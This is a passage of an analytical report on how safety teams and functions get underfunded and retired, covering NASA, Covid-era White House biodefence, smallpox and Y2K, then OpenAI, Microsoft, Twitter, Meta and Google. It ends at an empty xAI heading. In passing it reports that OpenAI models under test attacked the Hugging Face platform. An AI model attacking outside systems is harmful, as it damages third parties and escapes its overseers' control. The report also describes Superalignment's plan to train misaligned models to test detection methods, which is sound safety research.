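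Few people outside government noticed until Covid-19 arrived. In March 2020 Beth Cameron, the directorate's first head, wrote in the Washington Post that Trump had closed it. She argued that a dedicated group could have pushed the government to respond sooner. A few days later Tim Morrison, who had led the merged directorate, replied in the same newspaper that nobody had dissolved anything. He said that the NSC had grown too large, that the merger brought together specialists whose work overlapped, and that the biodefence work continued.

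Both accounts can be mostly true. A named group lost its leader and ceased to exist, so this was a retirement, though that doesn't show whether the work shrank. The administration published a national biodefence strategy in September 2018, four months after the merger, which supports Morrison's account. But the head of the merged group had to divide his attention between epidemics and nuclear weapons, and no one at Ziemer's level worked on epidemics alone, which supports Cameron's. Counting the people who worked mainly on epidemics before and after the merger would have been more useful than arguing over the word "dissolved".

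The need had not fallen. In January 2019, US intelligence agencies warned publicly that the country remained vulnerable to the next flu pandemic or large outbreak. But the scale of Covid-19 doesn't show that the merger did much harm. The American response went wrong in many ways, including the first diagnostic tests, and a White House directorate might have prevented few of these failures.

President Biden restored the separate directorate in January 2021, with Cameron in charge. Congress later created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness. The dedicated team came back after a disaster, as NASA's did, and no one first had to prove that its absence had caused the disaster.

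### Smallpox vaccination

Routine smallpox vaccination is the clearest case of a safety function that ended because the hazard did. The United States had not had a case since 1949, but its doctors still vaccinated about 14 million people in 1968, and nine of them died of complications. In 1971 federal health officials recommended ending routine vaccination, and it stopped the next year, while smallpox was still spreading in Asia and Africa. They judged that doctors could contain an imported case quickly enough that the risk of an outbreak no longer justified the deaths from routine vaccination.

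The World Health Organization (WHO) had a harder problem, because it had to show there was no smallpox anywhere. From 1967 to 1979 the global campaign cost about $300 million, much of which the affected countries paid. In the early 1970s, a WHO expert committee decided that a country could count as free of smallpox only after at least two years without a case, and only if its surveillance was good enough to have found one.

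The condition on surveillance matters most, because without it a government could meet the test by no longer looking for cases. NASA similarly missed a trend in its O-rings because nobody plotted the data. Searchers went from house to house and offered rewards for reports of new cases. International commissions, made up largely of experts from outside each country, visited to examine the evidence.

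The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. A global commission certified eradication in December 1979, and WHO's member states accepted its conclusion in May 1980 and recommended ending vaccination except for researchers at special risk. But they kept a reserve of vaccine, continued to investigate rumoured cases and restricted which laboratories could hold the virus. A laboratory outbreak in Birmingham, England, had killed a woman in 1978, almost a year after the last natural case.

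Even ending smallpox vaccination had a drawback. The vaccine also protects against mpox, a related disease that became much more common in central Africa as the vaccinated generations aged. WHO had foreseen some of this and recommended continued mpox surveillance. Stopping vaccination was still clearly right, but the case does show that a safety function may protect people from more than the hazard it was set up to address.

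### The Year 2000 council

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that software would read 2000 as 1900. In February 1998 President Clinton set up a council on Year 2000 conversion under John Koskinen, a former budget official. Its small staff had the job of pressing federal agencies and the power, banking and transport industries to repair their own systems. The federal government spent about $8.5 billion on repairs, and the Commerce Department estimated that the whole country spent about $100 billion.

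The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion had an unusually clear test for when to close, because the hazard had a known date. Congress's auditors and a House subcommittee had publicly graded the agencies' progress, so the council was not the only judge of its own work. Its staff monitored the change of year from an information centre, and did so again on 29 February because some programs mishandled the leap year. The council then wrote a final report and closed in the spring of 2000.

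Very little had gone wrong, and people have argued ever since about why. Sceptics pointed out that Italy, Russia and other countries had spent far less and also had few failures, and concluded that much of the American effort had been wasted. Koskinen's side answered that those countries depended less on computers and, because they started late, could use repairs others had already paid for.

The sceptics' comparison is good evidence that the last billions spent achieved little, but it is weak evidence that the problem was imaginary, because programmers found and fixed many real faults before 2000. Some faults that they missed did damage. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated mothers' ages after the change of year and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

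This dispute matters a great deal for deciding whether to set up such a council, but hardly at all for deciding whether to close one. Both sides could agree on closure because, by March 2000, the repairs had either worked or been unnecessary. However, some programmers had only postponed the fault by telling software to read the years 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019. A few of those systems failed in January 2020, long after anyone was watching for the fault.

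### What separated a real end of need from a mistaken one

| Case | Who measured the hazard | Closing criterion | Monitoring afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA before Challenger | NASA logged the damage, but nobody analysed the trend | For one panel only: the end of flight testing | Weaker, because the cuts fell on the people who did it |
| NASA in the 1990s | A consulting firm, and outside review teams | None; budget targets drove the cuts | Fewer than half the mandatory inspections, plus outside reviews |
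| Office of Technology Assessment | Nobody | None | Congress's auditors took up similar work years later |
| Pandemic directorate | The intelligence agencies | None | A merged group, whose strength is in dispute |
| Smallpox vaccination | International commissions | Two years without a case, under good surveillance | Checks on rumours and laboratories, and a vaccine reserve |
| Year 2000 council | Federal agencies, with auditors and Congress checking | The date had passed | Until after the leap day |

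Measuring a risk was not enough to protect a safety function. The intelligence agencies described the risk of a pandemic plainly, and the consulting firm gave a numerical estimate of the risk to the shuttle, but the cuts didn't depend on either assessment. For smallpox, measurement did determine when vaccination could end worldwide. A criterion for closing a safety function can also be worthless if it refers to the wrong thing, as NASA's rule for its Crew Safety Panel did.

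Smallpox and the Year 2000 fault were also unusually easy to bring to a definite end. Doctors could recognise smallpox on sight, the virus had no animal host, and the date of the Year 2000 fault was known in advance. The shuttle is a closer comparison for a company that keeps releasing new AI models, because a run of good results with one version is only weak evidence about the next.

These five selected cases can't show how often organisations underfund a safety function or close one too early. Some are well known because of what happened afterwards. Two shuttle crews died, and a pandemic drew attention to a White House reorganisation. As with Rasmussen's disasters, the selection leaves out agencies that made similar cuts and had no accident.

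## What happened to OpenAI's safety teams?

OpenAI retired three dedicated safety teams between May 2024 and early 2026: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and mission alignment. It may also have retired a fourth, the preparedness team, in July 2026, but this is disputed. The evidence is weaker than for NASA, where official investigators could demand staffing figures and memos. Most of it comes from OpenAI's announcements, former employees and journalists' anonymous sources, and a little is sworn testimony from a lawsuit.

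### Superalignment and the compute pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company had no way to steer such a system or stop it going rogue, and it wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who already ran OpenAI's alignment research. Leike said most of his earlier team had joined Superalignment, as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reports. When OpenAI closed Superalignment, it therefore also ended most of what remained of that earlier team.

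The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on enormous amounts of compute. Developers relied heavily on people to judge a model's answers during training, which stops working once people can't tell whether an answer is right. The team meant to use other AI systems to help judge answers. It would also study whether a model that behaves well on tasks people can check behaves equally well on tasks they can't. As a final test, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether its methods detected them. Nearly all of this work required training and running large models, so even a well-staffed team couldn't have got far with few chips.

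OpenAI worded its compute pledge in two ways on the same page. At the top, it said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment.

Both versions base the pledge on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more chips. The longer version also doesn't specify when the compute would arrive or who would get it. OpenAI called the team its main bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute, and those teams' work could presumably count towards the 20 per cent. Leike does not seem to have worried about any of this at the time. According to AIwire, he wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

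### What the team received

About six people who knew the Superalignment team's work told Fortune anonymously that the team never got the compute it was promised. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter and that Superalignment's allocation was far below 20 per cent. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, but management routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

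One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would count the 20 per cent. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. If it meant to provide 20 units every year, it owed the team about 17 by the time the team closed ten months later. At 5 units a year, it owed about 4. If it meant to provide 1 unit a year for three years and the rest in the fourth, it owed less than 1. All of Kahn's sources agreed the team never got anything close to 20 per cent, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024, because it would also be true under the slower schedules.

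The refused requests are better evidence of underfunding because they don't depend on how anyone interprets the pledge. But most research groups at an AI company probably ask for more chips than they get. Kahn doesn't report how often management refused other groups, so his account doesn't establish that OpenAI treated Superalignment worse than them.

His sources may also have sympathised with the team, though they took a risk by talking. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause and that OpenAI had never enforced it.

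Five of the sources said the chip shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within a week. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the shortage had existed since the team's first days.

The disagreement matters for judging motives. A shortage from the start looks like ordinary competition for scarce chips, but one that got worse after the vote could also have been punishment of Sutskever's team. Kahn doesn't report anyone alleging this, and a team without a strong advocate would probably have gotten fewer chips anyway.

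### Leike's resignation and the end of Superalignment

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and Leike resigned a few days later. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Fortune (2024), he also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a "breaking point". In other posts he described his team as "sailing against the wind" for the previous few months and sometimes "struggling for compute". Leike is the only named source for the compute shortage in Kahn's account.

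Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted to emphasize testing models in development much more than theorizing about how to make far more powerful ones safe. Kahn doesn't quote them on the refused requests. Their view of the research is defensible, since it is hard to test ideas about systems that don't exist yet. But less than a year earlier, OpenAI had promised a fifth of its compute to that research because it expected current methods to fail on superintelligent systems.

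OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that the team was ending and moved them to other jobs in the company. It said it had brought them into its research arm instead of keeping them separate, Aaron Holmes reported in The Information. John Schulman, another co-founder, was to take over Leike's duties, according to TechYes. Schulman left for Anthropic that August, the newsletter Obsolete later reported. Because he was available in May, OpenAI could have kept the team and put him in charge. It didn't, which suggests that management wanted to organise the work differently and wasn't only responding to the loss of both heads.

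Within about ten days of closing the team, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee would spend 90 days reviewing the company's safeguards before advising the board. It was not a replacement for the team's 25 researchers. Its members included Schulman, Aleksander Mądry, who ran preparedness, and Lilian Weng, who led safety work on OpenAI's existing systems. By April 2025 all three had left the company or changed jobs, according to Obsolete.

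Superalignment's work was clearly still needed. OpenAI had said that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety communities that it was solved. This was the closest the company came to defining when the work would be finished, and Altman and Brockman didn't claim to have met that standard. The shortage of compute probably hurt the team's results. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that the lack of chips had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

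Superalignment's end does not fit the last step of the underfund-and-retire pattern, because neither OpenAI's reply to Leike nor its account of the reorganisation includes any complaint that the team had done badly. If underfunding ended the team, it probably did so by helping to drive out Leike, without anyone having to judge the team a failure.

### AGI Readiness

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that people there who focused on AGI safety and preparedness were "increasingly marginalized". He thought Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power" since the board crisis, in which three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. He also said he had no access to what was going on behind the scenes.

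The AGI Readiness team closed two months later. It studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, and was particularly concerned that a few companies might control most of the world's AI capability. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on the subject, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years, and other departments absorbed his team. He said he was leaving partly because of limits on what he could publish, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI. Neither complaint was about money or chips. Obsolete, the source for this account, does not report the team's size, any promise of resources to it, or any reason from OpenAI for closing it.

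Rosie Campbell, a former member of the team, testified about its end in May 2026. She was a witness for Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had sued the company for abandoning its charitable mission. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said that OpenAI gave the team's members a chance to find other jobs in the company, but that she left because she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted to do. This is some evidence that the work shrank when the team ended, though it comes from one person whom Musk's side chose to call.

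The Mendocino Voice also reports that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that both AGI Readiness and Superalignment would close. Superalignment had already ended in May, so the report probably combines two separate events. Courthouse News reports that she left at the end of 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded two safety teams, which fits the other evidence better.

The trial added little information about compute. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers that the trial was not about AI's safety risks, according to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that OpenAI needed computing power to develop commercial products, but said that its mission didn't necessarily require it. None of the testimony in these reports concerned the 20 per cent pledge or the refused requests.

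Several witnesses disputed Musk's claim that OpenAI had given up its safety commitments (Miller, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*, 2026). The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026). The judge limited the evidence on safety, so one can infer very little from the verdict about how OpenAI treated its safety teams.

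### Mission alignment

OpenAI announced the mission alignment team on 25 September 2024, about a month before AGI Readiness ended. Platformer notes that Murati announced her departure the same day. The new team may have taken over some of AGI Readiness's subject matter, since both dealt with AGI's effects on society, but neither Platformer nor Obsolete describes it as a successor.

OpenAI confirmed the transfer of the team's seven members in February 2026, as Ropek reported. There is no known evidence that OpenAI refused this team's requests or promised it a budget, so the case for underfunding is much weaker than for Superalignment.

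OpenAI made Joshua Achiam, the team's head, its "chief futurist", which would also have been odd if management thought he had failed, though companies do sometimes give an executive a grander title and less to run. Three months later, Achiam was among the witnesses who defended OpenAI's commitment to safety at the Musk trial. He was still an employee, so his testimony is weak evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with his believing that the company had starved his team of resources.

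### Preparedness before 2026

The preparedness team lasted longer than the others, but it lost two heads within a year. Mądry, a professor at MIT, ran it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning without a public announcement. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan managed the team day to day. In spring 2025 Candela stepped down to become, as he put it, an intern on a team that applies AI to healthcare.

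In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, focusing on areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. OpenAI had also put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, then led by Sandhini Agarwal. Sixteen months later, the Financial Times described a similar arrangement as a disbanding. By the spokesperson's description, OpenAI may have had no dedicated preparedness team in 2025, or may have had one without a head. Neither Obsolete nor The Next Web names a head for the roughly ten months before February 2026, when OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic.

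In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, which is another sign of how it funds safety work. A spokesperson suggested that this description wasn't "very fair" and said the company's safety practices were still rigorous. OpenAI had also released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before it published the safety report that classed the tool as a frontier model. The people writing the report may have had too little time, or the product team may have decided not to wait for them.

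In the same month OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework and dropped an earlier promise to test versions of its models that had extra training in risky subjects such as bioengineering. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy with the update overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Dropping tests can bring a team's workload in line with its resources without adding any resources. OpenAI may have had good technical reasons for the change, but it makes underfunding harder to detect because the team can't fall behind on tests it no longer has to run.

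One former employee told Obsolete that, from inside the company, they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised on safety, whether it had followed through, or who was doing the work.

### The disputed end of the preparedness team

Johannes Heidecke had run safety systems since 2024, and his responsibilities included preparedness evaluations. When he left in July 2026, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent head. According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

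In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models being tested had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI denied the report.

Both sides accept that the preparedness work continues under senior people in existing teams. The Next Web reports that Scandinaro has stayed with the company and now works on AI systems that improve themselves, which does not conflict with OpenAI's statement. OpenAI says AI self-improvement is one of the subjects with its own research leader.

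OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the Preparedness team still exists. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) includes the same statement. The spokesperson called Jain the head of safety and said the work reports to her. In July she had held that post only on an interim basis, so OpenAI had either made the appointment permanent or left out the word "interim". As of 18 August, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

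OpenAI's dedicated preparedness team probably ended when Scandinaro changed jobs, unless someone has since replaced him, because a dedicated team needs its own head. OpenAI may instead count everyone who does preparedness work as the team, in which case it has not disbanded the team. OpenAI could settle the question by naming a current head of preparedness and saying how many people report to them.

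Brockman gave the fullest explanation for the restructuring. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, he said that OpenAI's technical advances required "more robust" safeguards and that he expected the change to bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". This seems to be the closest anyone at OpenAI has come to criticising the old arrangement, and even Brockman cited the models' progress rather than the team's work. Management doesn't appear to have publicly blamed the team for the Hugging Face attack, although the team's job was to foresee such events.

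The best evidence in OpenAI's favor is that it slowed work on its next model in early August after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold. The company was evidently still measuring the risk and could still act on the result. But The Next Web points out that OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision. The decision also came within days of the reported disbanding, so the old team may have done much of the groundwork.

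### Robinson's resignation and the outside assessors

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In the passages that Mint quotes, he criticizes the company's culture and pace but doesn't mention denied requests for compute or unfilled jobs. He wrote that OpenAI sprints from one launch to the next and is "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He blamed the extreme confidence of people who expect to solve problems as they arise.

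Robinson asked AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also wanted new science, before anyone builds much more capable systems, to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking.

The pace of launches is partly a resource problem, because more frequent launches leave testers less time. But a bigger budget wouldn't address Robinson's main objection, because managers who assume they can fix any problem later may not listen to a well-equipped team either. Leike had complained about both OpenAI's priorities and a shortage of compute. If Robinson is right, OpenAI could have provided enough compute without fixing its priorities.

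OpenAI answered that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. It also said that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. This is a fair reply to the charge of recklessness but not really to the charge of overconfidence, since a company might not pause until something has gone wrong.

In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November OpenAI announced that staff from four AI safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal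 messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such programmes and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Even with better access, the assessors would be checking OpenAI's safety work, most of which its own staff would still have to do.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

None of the statements from OpenAI's leaders or spokespeople gives a team's poor performance as the reason for ending it.

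| Team | Reason OpenAI gave | What else may explain the change |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | The researchers should work within the wider research arm | Both heads left, one of them partly over compute, and management preferred testing current models |
| AGI Readiness | None reported | Its senior adviser resigned |
| Mission alignment | Routine reorganisation | Management wanted its head in a different role |
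| Preparedness (OpenAI denies ending it) | Closer integration with model development | Company-wide streamlining, and a new job for its head |

These public reasons are weak evidence of what managers thought. A company that called its own safety team ineffective would be admitting that it had released models without adequate checks, so a manager who thought the team was ineffective would probably still announce a reorganisation. Internal reviews or messages might show different reasons.

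OpenAI also breaks up teams that don't work on safety. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that the company dismantled its robotics team in late 2026 and moved the staff into research and product groups. Altman was urging employees to abandon side quests at the time, as he had been when the preparedness story broke. Some of what happened to the safety teams may therefore come from a general habit of folding specialist groups into larger ones. These changes aren't always permanent, since OpenAI wound down an earlier robotics effort in 2020 and rebuilt it in 2024.

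For robotics, however, OpenAI said it no longer needed a separate team because its general-purpose models could now handle robotics tasks without one. A simulation study by Nvidia offers some support for this. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model succeeded 74.8 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent for leading specialised models. One simulation isn't a strong test, but outsiders can at least check a claim of that kind. OpenAI's stated reasons for reorganising its safety teams don't include a claim that outsiders can check in this way.

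## What happened to safety teams at the other companies?

Most multi-year staffing figures for OpenAI's safety teams are missing. Microsoft's figures are good enough to show that one team disappeared while the company's total responsible AI staff grew.

### Microsoft

The Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply Microsoft's AI principles to products. A separate Office of Responsible AI wrote the principles, and product staff often couldn't tell how they applied to their work, a former employee said in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. In 2020 the Ethics and Society team had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. It later worked on the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products.

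In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, the vice-president in charge, told staff that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer wanted OpenAI's models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". One employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined. He said the team was "evolving" rather than going away, because product teams would now do more of the work. The people who stayed said they were too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023 Microsoft laid them off as part of 10,000 job cuts.

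| Date | Ethics and Society | All responsible AI staff | Full time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 30 | – | – |
| October 2022 | About 7 | – | – |
| May 2023 | 0 | Nearly 350 | 129 |
| End of 2023 | 0 | 400 | More than half |

The company-wide figures for May 2023 come from Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023), and the later ones from Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024). Nguyen's *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year* (2024) reports that the growth took place in the second half of 2023.

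Full-time staff therefore rose by more than half within a year of the closure, which supports Microsoft's claim that it was investing more. But the total is hard to interpret because about 220 of the 350 people in May 2023 worked on responsible AI only part of the time. If they gave it a fifth of their week, Microsoft had the equivalent of about 173 full-time staff, and if they gave it half, about 240. Some of the people it added later in the year were existing employees, as Bloomberg Law notes.

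A total like this also can't show whether a particular kind of work has ended. The last seven members of Ethics and Society were about 2 per cent of the May figure. Microsoft added seven times as many people later that year, but they may all have done different work from the team's.

The team seems to have been competent. In 2022 it tested Bing Image Creator, a tool built on an OpenAI model, and found that a prompt with an artist's name could produce pictures almost indistinguishable from the artist's own. It suggested blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response to the team's concerns. These accounts could both be true if Microsoft made other changes. The team found the problem before launch but had limited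 influence over Microsoft's response, and more staff might not have changed that.

Reviews of products have continued. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, plus more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. That is about 48 product reviews a week, but the count doesn't show how often a review changed a product.

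The company kept the work that was easy to count and disbanded the team that advised designers, as the theory of uneven measurement would predict. Montgomery's account also fits the theory, since he said product teams were taking over the work. The underfund-and-retire pattern requires a judgement that the team had performed poorly, but Montgomery gave pressure to ship as his reason.

### Twitter

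Twitter's machine-learning ethics team studied whether the company's algorithms treated people unfairly and published results that embarrassed the company. In 2021, under the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, the team confirmed that Twitter's automatic photo-cropping tool favoured white people over Black people and women over men. Twitter then largely stopped using the tool. The team also found that in six of seven countries the timeline boosted politicians on the right more than those on the left.

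Elon Musk bought Twitter at the end of October 2022 and laid off about half of its roughly 7,500 employees a week later. CNBC later reported that the layoffs included all but one member of the ethics team. Musk said he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day.

This looks like the simplest case of company-wide cuts, and those cuts must explain most of what happened. But they don't explain why the ethics team lost nearly everyone when half of the company stayed. If Twitter had chosen people at random, a team of ten would have had about a 1 per cent chance of losing nine or more. Managers often cut whole teams, though, so we can conclude only that someone probably chose this one.

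Yoel Roth, who then ran trust and safety at Twitter, said his department had lost only about 15 per cent of its staff and front-line moderators were the least affected. Advertisers would have noticed within days if nobody was removing abusive posts, but would hardly have noticed the end of a research programme on algorithmic bias.

The protection for trust and safety didn't last. Australia's online safety regulator reported in 2024 that the number of engineers working on trust and safety at the company had fallen from 279 to 55 by May 2023.

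Musk had owned the company for about a week when he closed its ethics team. That was too little time to underfund the team, see its work get worse and close it for that reason. The team's published research suggests that it was doing well when it ended.

### Meta

Meta's Responsible Innovation team looked for possible harms in new products, with advice from outside specialists and users. The Wall Street Journal reported that the team had about two dozen people, including engineers and ethicists, when Meta disbanded it in September 2022. Meta said that most of them would do similar work elsewhere in the company, but it didn't guarantee them jobs. This suggests that the work moved to other parts of Meta, though it's unclear how much of it did.

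Meta's Responsible AI team, set up in 2019, worked on problems such as unfair treatment by the company's algorithms. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta was splitting up the team. Most of its members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI and that the staff would keep supporting this work across the company.

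The Responsible AI team was already weak by then. Business Insider had reported that a restructuring earlier in 2023 left it "a shell of a team", and that it had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before it could act on its ideas. As at Microsoft, management shrank the team before ending it. This case fits the underfund-and-retire pattern as closely as any at these companies, because fewer staff and slow negotiations would have hurt almost any team's results.

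But Meta announced about 21,000 job cuts across the company between November 2022 and March 2023, which may explain much of the team's shrinkage. It had also just built a large generative AI group that needed people who knew about safety. Showing that the pattern fits would require evidence that Meta's leaders judged the team by its results and would have kept a more productive one.

Meta's later cuts were to risk review, which checks new features for dangers to privacy and users. Meta has run a formal privacy programme under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission since 2019. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from software. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still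 handle new or complicated ones. According to NPR, the documents also showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, the New York Times reported. Meta said the change reflected the maturity of its programme. This defence is unusual because it implies the work needs fewer people even if the hazards remain.

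Meta could also test this claim. Reviewers could take a random sample of the automated decisions, judge the same cases again without seeing the software's answers, and count the serious risks it missed. They would need to look at the product itself as well as the questionnaire, because the people filling it in want to launch, and software that relies on their answers can't find a risk they didn't recognise or mention.

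### Google

Google's Ethical AI team studied bias and other harms in machine learning. Its two heads, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, lost their jobs within three months of each other. In late 2020, Google asked Gebru to withdraw a paper she had written with Mitchell and others on the dangers of large language models, or to take the names of Google employees off it. Google said the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru set conditions for staying at the company. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 and accused her of moving confidential files outside the company.

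The dispute was not mainly about resources. Google put the team under a new head, Marian Croak, and in May 2021 she said the company would double its AI ethics research staff to 200. If that plan reflected Google's intentions, the company was willing to pay for more ethics research just after removing the two people best known for doing it. Gebru's supporters would say that a bigger team is weaker if it can't publish criticism of its employer's main technology, and hiring more people doesn't address that objection.

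Responsible Innovation, another Google team, checked projects against the company's AI principles. In 2022 Google moved it into the compliance unit of its global affairs division. Google said the move would give "more centralized governance across all Google product areas", but some members feared they would end up protecting Google more than its users, according to celebsover50.pages.dev's copy of *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, an article Wired first published in early 2024. Google then split the team after its founder left the post. Reviews of the most advanced models went to a council at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory.

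That April, Google's *Building for our AI future* announced that responsible AI teams from its research division would join DeepMind too, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to the central trust and safety department.

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was about to move DeepMind's responsibility team, of about 90 people, to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The responsibility team tests models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) puts the move in early September, as part of a wider reorganisation.

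Members of the team feared that they would lose independence and have less access to the people developing Gemini, Google's family of models. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, they thought that without this access they might not know which research questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down, according to Drecksler (2026) in *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team*.

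Google replied that many of its teams work on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on its models and products. According to the Russian news report *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), Helen King, who leads DeepMind's responsibility work, assured staff that they would keep their access to DeepMind, computing power and head count.

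If King's assurance holds, the move didn't underfund the team. But the assurance doesn't resolve the worry about independence, and "access" could mean anything from a desk among Gemini's developers to permission to run tests on a finished model. The refused transfers are also ambiguous. They show that some people badly wanted to stay in DeepMind, but a manager who had promised to keep the team at 90 would have had a reason to refuse their requests.

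Moving testers out of the lab whose models they test has some merit. Under the European code, for example, the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product. But global affairs staff also have reason to prefer good news, because they have to defend the company's models to governments.

Other safety work stayed in DeepMind. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg leads its technical AGI safety teams, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). Teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security also remained there, according to an unsigned summary, Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*.

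The move came soon after Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, gave up running DeepMind day to day. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that the lack of a new chief executive meant Google was gradually absorbing the laboratory. The responsibility team may therefore have moved as part of that wider change, rather than because anyone at Google objected to its work.

On these facts, Google didn't retire the team, since the same 90 people apparently kept working together. The history still gives some reason for doubt. Google put one responsibility team into global affairs in 2022, moved others closer to the model builders in 2024, and sent DeepMind's team to global affairs in 2026. Each stated reason was sensible. But the 2024 argument for being close to the models had presumably become stronger by 2026, and Google's public statement doesn't explain why other considerations now outweighed it.

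### xAI

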